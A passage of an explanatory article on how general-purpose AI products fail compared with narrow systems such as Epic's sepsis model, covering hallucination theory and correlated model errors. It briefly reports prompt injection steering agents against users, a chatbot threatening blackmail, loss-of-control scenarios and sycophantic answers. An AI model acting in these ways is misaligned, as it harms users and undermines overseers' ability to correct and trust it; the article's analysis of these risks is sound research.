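# Reliability failures of general-purpose AI products and how they differ from failures of narrow systems

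## What it means for an AI product to be reliable

General-purpose AI products are software that people can use for many kinds of work, such as drafting a letter, summarising a contract, writing computer code or answering a medical question. The best known is ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. A reliability failure occurs when such a product does not do what its developer or user intended, even though nobody has attacked or misused it. The results range from a wrong sum to a court filing that cites nonexistent cases. Systems with a single job, such as predicting which hospital patients will develop sepsis, also fail, but it is easier to define failure for them in advance.

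Much of the vocabulary for these failures comes from the International AI Safety Report, a scientific evidence review that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. An interim edition appeared in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Each edition treats reliability under a different heading, and the definition has changed too.

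### Whose intention counts

Bengio (2025), in the *International AI Safety Report*, defined reliability as a system's ability to "consistently perform its intended function". A year later Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) defined it as the extent to which a system "functions as intended by the developer or user". The later definition makes reliability a matter of degree and drops the word "consistently". More importantly, it specifies whose intention counts. "Intended function" suits a smoke detector, whose purpose is known before it leaves the factory, but a chatbot's purpose at any given time depends on what someone types into it.

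The two editions differ less sharply than the two quotations suggest. The 2025 glossary already described a malfunction as a failure to operate as the developer or user intended, and the 2026 glossary keeps the older definition of reliability but adds the condition that the system is working under the circumstances its makers designed it for. This condition assumes that a product has an operating domain, which is the set of tasks, inputs and conditions its makers intended and tested it for.

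The "or" in the newer definition is ambiguous when the developer and the user want different things. Suppose a shop sets up a chatbot only to answer questions about orders, and a customer asks it for help with a tax return. If the chatbot declines, it does what the shop wanted but fails the customer. If it answers, it does what the customer wanted but not what the shop intended. Both responses are reliable if satisfying either party is enough, and neither is if both must be satisfied. This ambiguity does not affect most of the well-known cases, such as the invented court ruling, because nobody wanted those results. It does matter when advertising has led users to expect more than the developer ever tested, and anyone making a claim about reliability then needs to state whose intention they are using as the measure.

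Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) had already run into this difficulty in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, where they looked for a definition of a product that works and found none that held. Fitness for the intended use fails as a definition when that use is impossible. Vendors' claims are a poor standard because a vendor can choose specifications that do not solve the buyer's problem. Requiring a product to meet every stakeholder's expectations would bring in the whole of AI ethics. The researchers gave up on a precise definition and catalogued failures instead. The 2026 wording has the first of these problems, since a user can intend something that no system can do.

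### The thing that is reliable or not

A model is the trained program that turns inputs into outputs. A product is what the user receives, including one or more models, instructions, tools, an interface, documentation and marketing claims. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. The difference matters for reliability because the same model can do well in one product and badly in another. For example, a model on its own has no information about events after its training data ends, but a product that connects it to web search can often report them.

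The other distinction is between narrow and general-purpose systems. A narrow system performs one task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess or ranking search results. A general-purpose system can attempt a wide range of tasks, many of which the user chooses and the developer never foresaw. The line is not perfectly sharp. Bengio and colleagues count models that predict the structure of many classes of molecule as general-purpose because researchers can adapt them to various problems, though they look narrow to a layman.

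### Accuracy, safety, attack and loss of control

An AI product can have a good average score and still be unreliable. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers, and some lawyers took that as a reason to use it in practice. Bengio recounts that its ranking dropped substantially when researchers changed the test settings or compared it with people who had passed on their first attempt, and that lawyers who relied on it without adequate oversight faced professional consequences for its errors. An average score also doesn't show where errors occur. Two AI legal assistants might each answer 95 out of 100 questions correctly, with one making mistakes only on statutes passed in the last year and the other making them on any topic. A careful lawyer can work around the first assistant's errors but has to check every line the second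 one writes.

Reliability also differs from safety. A chatbot that miscounts the people in a holiday photograph has failed but harmed no one, and a product that works can still cause harm. Raji and colleagues describe Davone Jackson, whom an automated tenant-screening tool flagged with a false arrest record. He lost his place in low-income housing and spent nearly a year in a small motel room with his nine-year-old daughter. This was a reliability failure, since neither the developer nor the landlord wanted a false record. Had the arrest been real, the tool would have worked to specification, and Jackson and his daughter could still have ended up in the same room. That harm would not have been a reliability failure, because the definition is based on the intentions of developers and users, and Jackson was neither.

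Attackers can make a sound product misbehave. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in a web page or database, and an AI agent (a system that uses tools to pursue a goal over several steps) reads them and acts against its user's wishes. Because a hostile person causes the failure, preventing it is a security problem, even though the outcome may look just like an ordinary malfunction. Bengio and colleagues therefore cover such attacks in a separate text box, outside their main discussion of reliability.

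Loss of control is the hardest of these related concepts to distinguish from unreliability, because it also begins with a system doing something nobody intended. The term refers to scenarios in which one or more general-purpose systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. An early version of one leading chatbot told a user, a philosophy professor, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you". The chatbot had failed to function as intended, but its maker could still alter it or switch it off. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which systems use much greater capabilities to undermine oversight, and they consider it unclear whether incidents like the professor's foreshadow loss of control.

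### The question that comes before ethics

All of these distinctions depend on someone having asked whether the product works. Raji and colleagues argue that people who debate the ethics of AI often assume that it works without asking. They call this the functionality assumption and find it as much among the technology's critics as its promoters.

Audits, research and policy on AI often overlook whether the product works. Auditors of AI hiring tools check whether each protected group's pass rate is at least 80% of the highest group's, a rule of thumb in US employment law, but rarely mention any evidence that the tool picks out good employees. Much research on fairness looks for a trade-off with accuracy, which presumes that the model was accurate before it was made fairer. A right to an explanation may be meant to help rejected applicants do better next time, but advice drawn from a model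 that does not work won't help them. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidelines for AI in medical devices and the EU's AI Act, as drafted at the time, were exceptions that treated performance as important.

The argument for first asking whether a product works is that, if it doesn't, there is no need to weigh its benefits against its harms, which reasonable people will do differently. A failure to perform is also usually easier to measure and harder to dispute than a moral wrong. This argument is persuasive for a fraud detector that accuses honest people, but less so for a general-purpose product. Such a product may be very bad at legal citations and very good at tidying up prose, so one has to ask which tasks it works for, and for whom.

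Raji and colleagues also apply the argument to loss of control, where it is weaker. They reason that anyone who fears AI will work too well must first assume that it works at all. But a system can be quite capable without doing what its developer intends, and the reverse is also possible. Bengio and colleagues describe the capabilities of leading systems as "jagged". Some solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level when leading systems still struggled to count the objects in an image.

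### Ten ways for a product not to work

Raji and colleagues studied how AI products fail using a repository of more than 800 AI incidents and controversies, compiled with help from journalism professionals. They kept 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which a supposedly AI-based or data-driven technology had caused harm by failing. They tagged each case by the element that went wrong, then merged the tags into four groups with ten subtypes. Because every case had to involve a reported harm, the collection is good evidence that failures vary, but it can't be used to estimate how often products fail.

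Some tasks are impossible, either conceptually or practically. A task is conceptually impossible when the data has no connection to the thing being predicted. An example is inferring criminality from a person's face, which researchers at Harrisburg University announced in 2020 that they could do. A task is practically impossible when a connection might exist but the necessary data never will. Predictive policing, for example, would need accurate records of when and where crimes occur, but the records police have depend on which victims report crimes and where officers patrol.

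Engineering failures come from choices made during development, and the first kind is bad design. In 2015 the testing company ETS used voice recognition to find people who had paid someone else to sit their English exam for a British visa. ETS classified 58% of 58,459 UK tests as invalid and another 39% as questionable, and the Home Office, the interior ministry, began cancelling visas. Experts' estimates of the error rate ranged from 1% to 30%. Raji and colleagues concede that no one can be sure how ETS tuned the model, but they treat it as a system whose design did little to protect people who had not cheated.

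A reasonable design can still be implemented poorly. In 2011, Idaho set out to use a formula to calculate Medicaid assistance limits for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. Its team had to discard two-thirds of the historical records because of data entry errors and figures that made no sense, and it built the formula on the rest. The last engineering subtype is a missing safety feature, where a product lacks protection against errors that engineers expect and cannot eliminate. Nest sold a smoke and carbon monoxide detector that users could silence with a wave of the hand, then found in testing that they could do so by accident. No sensor reads gestures perfectly, and the device was dangerous because it had no failsafe behind the sensor, which led to a recall in 2014.

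Other products fail only once they are in use, and Raji and colleagues call these post-deployment failures. One subtype is a lack of robustness, where performance collapses when wording or surroundings change. Google's search, for example, once answered a query about what to do during a seizure with a list of things not to do, because the language model behind it handled negation badly. Another subtype is adversarial attack, such as the use of 3D-printed masks to fool face-detection systems, which the 2026 edition treats separately. Unanticipated interactions can cause failures without an attacker. The Las Vegas police ran almost half of one year's facial recognition searches on unsuitable images, which made false matches much more likely.

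Finally, communication failures arise from what people say about the product. The start-up ScaleFactor overstated its capabilities by claiming that its software could replace a small firm's accountants. Former employees said that dozens of human accountants did most of the work by hand, and some customers received books full of errors. Misrepresentation is subtler, because the product can do something, but not what the buyer wants. Amazon sold its facial recognition service Rekognition to police. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union of Northern California used it at the default setting to compare members of the US Congress with a database of mugshots, and got 28 false matches. Amazon replied that police should set the confidence threshold at 95% or 99%, but its promotion had used 80% or 85%, and the advice to go higher appeared in manuals that users did not read. The defaults, the manual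 and the sales pitch made the product unreliable, since the model was the same at every threshold.

### From functionality to reliability

The 2024 interim edition of the International AI Safety Report reproduced this taxonomy in full under the heading "product functionality issues" and attributed those issues mainly to people misunderstanding what a system could do and relying on it too much. The 2025 edition, whose writers included Bengio and Raji, changed the heading to "reliability issues" and attributed them to technical limitations and misconceptions about capabilities. It replaced the taxonomy with a short table of hallucinations (false or fabricated content that a model presents as fact), failures of common-sense reasoning, and failures of contextual knowledge, such as outdated or medically inaccurate answers.

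Bengio and colleagues use the heading "reliability challenges" in 2026 and emphasise the behaviour of models, which even developers often cannot explain or predict. They list five types of failure. The first three can affect any AI system, while the other two are specific to agents and to groups of agents working together.

| Type of failure | Examples in the 2026 edition |
|---|---|
| Hallucination | Citing a precedent that does not exist; inventing a reduced fare for bereaved passengers; giving inaccurate medical or outdated information |
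| Basic reasoning failure | Getting a calculation wrong; missing a simple causal relationship |
| Out-of-distribution failure (on unfamiliar or unusual inputs) | Misclassifying an image when the background lighting or context shifts |
| Tool use failure | Exposing a user's private image by sending it to a third-party tool; losing track of information in short-term working memory |
| Multi-agent system failure | Mismanaging a shared resource because each agent's incentives conflict with the common goal |

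Outdated and medically inaccurate answers, which had their own category in 2025, now count as hallucinations. This uses the word too broadly, since an answer that was true two years ago is outdated rather than made up. Impossible tasks and communication failures have no row, although the surrounding text still warns that users tend to trust output that sounds confident.

The 2026 table classifies failures by what an observer sees going wrong, while the 2022 taxonomy classifies them by where people went wrong in making and selling the product. In the table, the airline chatbot's invented bereavement fare is a hallucination. In the taxonomy, it might be a missing safety feature, if nobody built a check against the airline's policy, or an overstated capability, if the supplier had promised that no check was needed. An engineer trying to lower the error rate will get more from the table, while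 a court or a buyer who wants to know who should have acted differently needs the taxonomy.

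## How failures of general-purpose products differ from those of narrow ones

### The Epic sepsis model

The Epic Sepsis Model is one of the most widely used narrow AI products in medicine. It is meant to warn hospital staff that a patient is developing sepsis, a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic health record software, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals have sepsis. Early treatment improves a patient's chances of survival, but doctors often can't tell whether a patient has sepsis while it is developing.

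The model performs a single task, which is to calculate a patient's risk score, between 0 and 100, every 15 minutes. It uses the demographic details, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and medical history in the patient's record. If the score reaches a threshold, staff get an alert. Epic fitted the formula, a type of logistic regression, to the records of 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems and suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

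Epic's documentation reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

Researchers at the University of Michigan, whose hospitals used the model, tested this claim on their own patients. Their paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), covers 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. To establish which patients had actually had sepsis, the researchers combined the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention with a second definition that required a diagnostic code plus signs of inflammation and organ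 failure within six hours of each other.

The AUC was 0.63. The following counts are derived from the published totals and use Michigan's threshold of 6.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model raised an alert in only 33% of hospital stays with sepsis (its sensitivity), and only 12% of stays with an alert involved sepsis. Staff would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. Healthcare Innovation puts the number at 15 if the model alerts only once per patient. If staff instead re-examined patients at every high score, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would need 109 examinations to find one case. Doctors also learned little from the alerts that they didn't already know. Only 183 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 7%, had triggered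 an alert and had not received timely antibiotics.

Epic disputed the study. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, quotes its objection that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that should come before real use. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but missed even more cases. It would not have changed the AUC, which doesn't depend on any one threshold. Epic's stronger point was that staff might otherwise have missed the 183 patients. According to Healthcare Innovation, the company also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked its system to a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. An alarm that is often wrong can still do some good if staff have time to respond to it.

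### What made the failure measurable

Karandeep Singh, one of the leaders of the Michigan study, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the study and Epic had defined sepsis differently; he did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the start of each case from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model built on such data predicts which cases clinicians will notice and when.

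The disagreement was precise. Both definitions classify each hospital stay as sepsis or no sepsis and give the illness a starting time, so anyone with the records can calculate the model's performance under each.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) used Michigan's records to test whether the scores came early enough to be useful. The study covered 77,582 hospital stays, 3,766 of them with sepsis. The AUC was 0.87 when it included every score up to discharge. It fell to 0.62, close to the earlier result, when it included only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It fell again to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when the study also excluded scores from after staff had begun to act by ordering antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis).

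The most likely explanation is that the score rose partly because doctors had already started treatment, since antibiotics were among the model's inputs. This may not explain the whole drop, because patients also have less information in their records early in their stay, which makes prediction harder for any model. The researchers could see the problem only because the hospital had recorded when each score, order and symptom appeared.

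A fixed task and a recorded outcome make independent validation possible, but they don't guarantee that anybody will do it. According to Fierce Healthcare, the Michigan team described its study as the first independent validation of Epic's model. By then, 170 of Epic's customers were using the model. In 2022, Epic released a rebuilt version that used an international definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3. The company said this definition did not exist when it developed the original, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

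*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 depending on the site, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. Yet in August 2025, four years after the first validation, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations were still using the old version.

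### The same ward with a general-purpose assistant

Suppose a hospital gives its nurses a general-purpose assistant that can read patients' records and respond to typed requests. One nurse asks it to summarise a feverish patient's night. Another asks for a letter explaining a treatment to a patient's family. A third pastes in test results and asks whether she should worry about sepsis.

The question about sepsis resembles the job of Epic's model, but the correct response is much less clear. The nurse might want a probability, a list of warning signs, or advice on whether to call a doctor. Epic and the Michigan researchers each had a specification for the model, although they disagreed about what it should be. The assistant would need a separate specification for every kind of request, and nobody can write them all in advance.

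The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), the interim edition of the International AI Safety Report, suggests that the medical exam scores developers can cite can mislead people, much as GPT-4's bar exam score misled some lawyers. An exam also covers only the questions its examiners set, which leaves out tasks such as writing a letter to a worried family.

The nurses decide what to use the assistant for, not the developer. At Michigan, every hospital stay was a case of the task Epic had built its model for, so ten months of stays gave a fair sample of the work. There is no such sample for the assistant until nurses start using it, and the sample goes out of date as they learn what it is good at. The hospital could write test requests in advance, but these would cover only the uses someone had thought of. Software development has already run into this problem.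 The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* notes that researchers have thoroughly evaluated language models on writing code, including on realistic tasks, yet practical experience still suggests the models can introduce critical bugs that programmers overlook.

The answers are also hard to mark. If the hospital collected a thousand of the assistant's overnight summaries to find out how many were good, it would have no single correct version to compare each one with, because two experienced doctors could summarise the same night differently and both be right. Later test results may show whether a patient had sepsis, but nothing in the record will settle whether a summary was adequate. The hospital can pay doctors to mark the summaries, but it first has to tell them what counts as a serious omission, and they will still disagree about some.

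This is a difference of degree, because the sepsis labels have flaws too. Wong and colleagues acknowledged in 2026 that Sepsis-3 relies on staff having ordered cultures and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated would count as not having had it. But this is one gap in one label, and researchers can estimate its size by having doctors review a sample of charts.

Epic's false alarms were easy to notice on the ward, and a nurse who checked eight flagged patients to find one case would soon learn how far to trust an alert. Staff couldn't see the misses at the time, since a patient without an alert looks the same whether or not the model is right, but the researchers could count all 1,709 of them afterwards.

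If the assistant writes that a patient's lactate was normal when nobody had measured it, the sentence reads just like a true one, and the sentences around it may well be true. The nurse can discover the mistake only by checking the record, which is the work she wanted the summary to save her. An auditor has the same problem with many more summaries.

### One model beneath many products

Epic's model does one job at many hospitals, while the model inside the nurses' assistant might also power a law firm's research tool, a recruiter's screening software and a bank's helpline. A single weakness could then affect seemingly unrelated products. This is a correlated failure, in which several products or components fail on the same cases. Buying from different vendors protects against it only if their models make different mistakes.

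*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines whether different models make the same mistakes. It uses multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. One, from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, covers 349 models on 12,032 questions, and the other, Stanford University's Helm, covers 71 models on 14,042 questions. Two good models will agree on most questions because both are right, so the paper compares each pair only on questions both got wrong and counts how often they chose the same wrong answer.

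If a question has *k* options and two models each pick a wrong one at random, they will pick the same one with probability 1/(*k* − 1). That is 33% on Helm, where every question had four options, and about 13% on the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten. The actual averages were 60% on Helm and 42% on Hugging Face, and nearly every pair of models agreed more often than chance.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. Pairs of more accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture. The strangest pair was Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, which had no publicly stated connection that the researchers knew of. Both were wrong on about 22% of the questions, and on those they gave the same answer more than 99% of the time, so a buyer would have gained almost nothing by using one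 to check the other.

The comparison with random guessing probably makes the models look more alike than they are. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people taking the same exam would also tend to choose the tempting ones. Answer keys can also be wrong, and good models that agree on the true answer then count as sharing an error. This may partly explain why accurate models appear to share more errors. But a buyer who wants one model to catch another's mistakes has a problem whenever both choose the same tempting wrong answer, even if people would have chosen it too.

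Earlier work had found the same tendency on questions that every model got wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) reports on 37 models and more than 12,000 questions, 160 of which no model answered correctly. If the models had chosen at random among the nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about 23% to 100% across the 160 questions.

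One common remedy for unreliable answers is to ask several models and take the majority answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tests this with 15 models. On questions that models got wrong, an average of 87% of the failing models chose the same wrong option. The majority answer was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right on more than 99% of questions.

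Shared errors also distort testing. Human markers are slow and expensive, so researchers often have one model judge another's answers. Kim and colleagues simulated this by using one model's answers as the answer key for the rest. Every judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. Some judges gave especially inflated scores to models from their own company. A hospital that used a second model to mark its thousand summaries might miss the errors that both models make.

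The effects can reach people who never use the products. In a third dataset, Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. They simulated 20 firms hiring for the same job, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants on its own ranking. If every firm ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of them (0.75 to the power of 20) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, the figure was around 20%. Some of those people were presumably poor candidates whom any sensible recruiter would turn down, so this is not an error rate, but applying to 20 firms still gave an applicant far fewer than 20 independent chances.

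Narrow products can fail together too. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that the first version of Epic's model had fixed coefficients. Every hospital that used it therefore had the same formula with the same weaknesses. But those weaknesses were confined to sepsis care, and a published study from Michigan was directly useful to every other hospital with the model. When the same model is used for both legal research and summarising patients' records, it is much harder to know who should read about a flaw found in the legal research tool.

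### Whether general-purpose products are harder to vet

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* argues that it is harder to vet general-purpose tools for readiness before people rely on them than to vet narrower or less capable ones, because it can be difficult to define which uses are unsuitable or premature and to restrict those uses.

Epic's model avoids both difficulties. It can't write letters, so it doesn't need a rule against writing them. The developer of the nurses' assistant has to anticipate each unsuitable use and prevent it without also preventing good ones. Suppose the hospital decides that the assistant must not diagnose. If a nurse asks whether her patient has sepsis, the assistant refuses to answer. If she asks for a summary of anything worrying in the chart, it describes a possible infection and falling blood pressure. This summary is permitted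 but close to a diagnosis, and a rule strict enough to prevent it would also rule out most useful summaries. The report concedes that substantial progress on restricting uses is feasible, which seems right for uses that are easy to recognise, such as a request for a prescription.

The report's emphasis on misunderstanding as a cause of failure suggests that general-purpose and narrow products fail in similar ways. People misunderstand many kinds of products, and according to the report, general-purpose ones "may be no different" in that respect. The Epic case supports this. Hospitals bought a narrow product with a precise figure attached, but the figure depended on a definition of sepsis that few doctors would have chosen. Even if buyers of both kinds are misled in the same way, though, they may still differ in what they can do about it. Michigan could check Epic's figure against records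 it already had, while a hospital with doubts about its assistant would first have to decide what to measure.

Another reply is that narrow products often have unclear operating domains too. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that validations of Epic's first sepsis model had produced AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. The lowest figure equals the one from the strict test by Kamran and colleagues, so the range reflects differences in method as well as between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

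The 2026 validation by Wong and colleagues is the best evidence on this point, because it applied one method at all four health systems. Each system had tuned the new version to its own past patients, but the results still varied widely. The threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, 13% of alerts were correct at Michigan and 26% at Oregon Health & Science University. The model also couldn't give reliable scores in a patient's first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria within that hour and had no blood count, so the researchers had to exclude them.

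Even for a narrow product, nobody could have defined the operating domain from the task alone. But a hospital could measure the factors that mattered, such as how common sepsis is among its patients and how quickly it completes blood counts. The assistant's performance may depend on all of these factors and also on which of countless tasks it is doing. A hospital validating the assistant therefore has to cover the same range of patients as it would for Epic's model, but for many tasks instead of one.

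The second version of Epic's model suggests that narrow products can still be checked as they grow more complex. It uses an ensemble of decision trees, which is more complicated than the old formula, but four health systems validated it using only its scores and the outcomes. Some researchers had expected complexity to make narrow products almost as hard to check as general-purpose ones. In an editorial published with the 2021 study, which Fierce Healthcare quotes, researchers from the University of California, San Francisco and Kaiser Permanente warned that complex prediction tools "may present insurmountable barriers to local external validation". The assistant is difficult to check mostly because it lacks a comparable outcome, and a simpler model would not supply one.

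General-purpose products also have advantages when something unexpected happens. Epic's model works from fixed fields in the record, while the assistant can accept a note in a nurse's shorthand, ask whether anyone has taken blood, and revise its answer when she mentions that the patient takes steroids, which can mask a fever. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* cites evidence that some more capable general-purpose systems are less likely to behave incoherently when a situation differs from their training data.

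A narrow system can also be built to handle unfamiliar cases, but in a more limited way. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) presents a sepsis model called COMPOSER that detects patients unlike those in its training data, to reduce false alarms. It can withhold a prediction for such a patient, but it can't ask the nurse what is unusual about him.

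These advantages come with drawbacks. The same interim report describes how language models adjust their stated views to match the user's, whether or not the user is right. A nurse who is wrong about a patient can therefore lead the model to replace a good answer with a bad one. Conversation also makes testing harder, because the final answer depends on what the nurse says along the way. A test has to include a nurse who behaves realistically, for example by sometimes forgetting to mention the steroids.

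Despite these replies, the argument about vetting still gives good reason to think that a hospital will know less about its assistant than it could know about a sepsis alarm, but it doesn't show that the assistant will fail more often. Patients had also benefited little from the sepsis alarm being easy to vet, because it spread to hundreds of hospitals before any independent researcher had published a check on it.

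### Giving a general-purpose model a single job

If open-ended use causes the problems, a hospital could restrict a general-purpose model to one task. The simplest way is to instruct it to discuss only sepsis. This narrows the subject, but nurses can still phrase their questions however they like, and someone still has to read and judge the free-text answers.

A stricter method is to have the model produce a score. *Transforming sepsis management*, a review of AI in sepsis care, lists COMPOSER-LLM, a system that combines ordinary health records with predictors from a language model. In a pilot, it caught 68% to 72% of sepsis cases, and 32% to 36% of its alerts were correct. These figures look far better than those for Epic's first model at Michigan, but they come from an early pilot with different patients, and the review calls the language model's robustness unproven. Researchers can calculate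 such figures when the output is a score and the outcome is in the record, because they can then fill in the same four cells of alerts and cases as they did for Epic.

The Colombian law test falls between these methods. It uses multiple-choice questions about one country's law, so it gives an exact accuracy for each model. The best model answered 90.5% of these exam-style questions correctly, but clients don't give lawyers a list of possible answers, so a law firm would still need to test how well the model drafts advice.

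Restricting a general-purpose model's job makes it possible to test it with most, but not all, of the rigor possible for a narrow system, provided that the restriction fixes the form of the output and someone records the right answer. If the model reads doctors' notes, their wording can vary far more than the numbers in a laboratory field, so good results on last year's notes may not carry over to a doctor who writes differently. The supplier may also replace the underlying model, and the restriction doesn't remove any weakness the product shares with others.

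The restriction that makes the product testable also removes most of what the hospital wanted from a general-purpose product. The restricted version can't write the letter to the family or ask about the steroids. That loss may well be worth accepting for a decision as consequential as a sepsis alert, but it isn't for tidying up a nurse's prose, where she can see at a glance whether the result is good.

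| | Epic's sepsis model | General-purpose assistant on a ward | General-purpose model that only scores sepsis risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | One, though people dispute the definition of sepsis | A different one for each kind of request | One, with the same dispute |
| Who chooses the task | Developer | User | Developer or hospital |
| Right answer | In the record, with some mislabelled cases | Often several, and none in the record | In the record, with some mislabelled cases |
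| How errors appear | False alarms are obvious; misses show up in an audit | Errors read like correct answers | False alarms are obvious; misses show up in an audit |
| Unclear part of the operating domain | Patients and hospitals | Patients, hospitals, tasks and wording | Patients, hospitals and the wording of notes |
| Missing information | Score may be unreliable | Can ask for it | Score may be unreliable |
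| Who shares its weaknesses | Other hospitals with the same model | Products in any field with the same or a similar model | Products in any field with the same or a similar model |

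## False and fabricated answers

A hospital assistant hallucinates when it reports a normal lactate level that nobody measured. Air Canada's chatbot hallucinated when it wrongly told a customer that he could claim the airline's bereavement fare after travelling. Models also hallucinate when they supply lawyers with nonexistent cases for court filings, and these cases have parties, a court and a year, just as real ones do.

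*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model. Kalai and colleagues asked it for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. The researchers argue that learning from text makes some errors of this kind unavoidable at first, and that later training and testing favour models that guess.

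### How learning from text produces errors

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, whose sentences are not labeled true or false. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. Training adjusts the model until the probabilities it gives to pieces of text match how often such text occurs.

In text, a date nearly always follows the words "Adam Kalai was born on". A model can learn this from millions of sentences about other people without having seen Kalai's birthday. It then spreads its probability over many dates, and when it has to answer, it produces one of them in the same assured style as the text it learned from. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article that accompanied the paper, compares this to labelling photographs of pets with the pets' birthdays. An algorithm can learn to tell cats from dogs because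 they look different, but nothing in a photograph reveals a birthday. Large models rarely misspell words because spelling also follows patterns, but they still get dates wrong.

Kalai and colleagues make this precise by linking writing to a simpler job, which is deciding whether a given response is valid. They imagine a test in which half the items are valid responses from the training text and half are errors picked at random from all the plausible ones. Any base model can take this test. It accepts a response if it gives that response a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and rejects it otherwise. They prove that

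error rate when writing ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid responses. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's own output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does.

The proof covers two kinds of misclassification. If the model wrongly accepts an error, it must have given that error a probability above 1/|E|. The error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the model writes it at least twice as often as it counts towards the misclassification rate. If the model wrongly rejects some valid responses, those responses make up twice as large a share of the training text as of the test. When δ is zero, the share of the model's own output that falls below the threshold must equal their share of the training text. Valid responses below the threshold can make up at most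 |V|/|E| of the model's output, so the rest of the output below the threshold must be errors.

A question about someone's birthday has two valid responses (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong dates, so the ratio of valid to wrong responses, |V|/|E|, is about 0.5%. A well-calibrated model that misclassifies 10% of birthday claims when tested on telling valid ones from false ones will therefore write false ones at least 19.5% of the time (twice 10%, minus 0.5%).

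The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors and that questions come from the same distribution as those in training. Neither assumption is realistic, but Kalai and colleagues expect violations to raise error rates. The assumption that δ is small matters more. They argue that if δ were large, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would improve the model's predictions, and ordinary pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement.

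The theorem doesn't depend on the model's architecture or on its writing one word at a time. But it applies to base models, and people mostly use products built on models that have been trained further. A program that looks up a fixed set of questions in a database and otherwise answers "I don't know" never hallucinates. The theorem doesn't apply to it because it isn't designed to imitate the full range of text.

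### Facts that appear only once

Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. Kalai and colleagues give a lower bound on how often a base model gets such facts wrong. The bound depends on the singleton rate, which is the number of questions whose answer appears exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

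The singleton rate estimates how much the model has never seen. It comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating the probability that the next item in a sample will be new. If many items have appeared only once so far, many more are probably still missing. The model may still answer correctly about the birthdays it saw only once, since it may have memorised them.

The full bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

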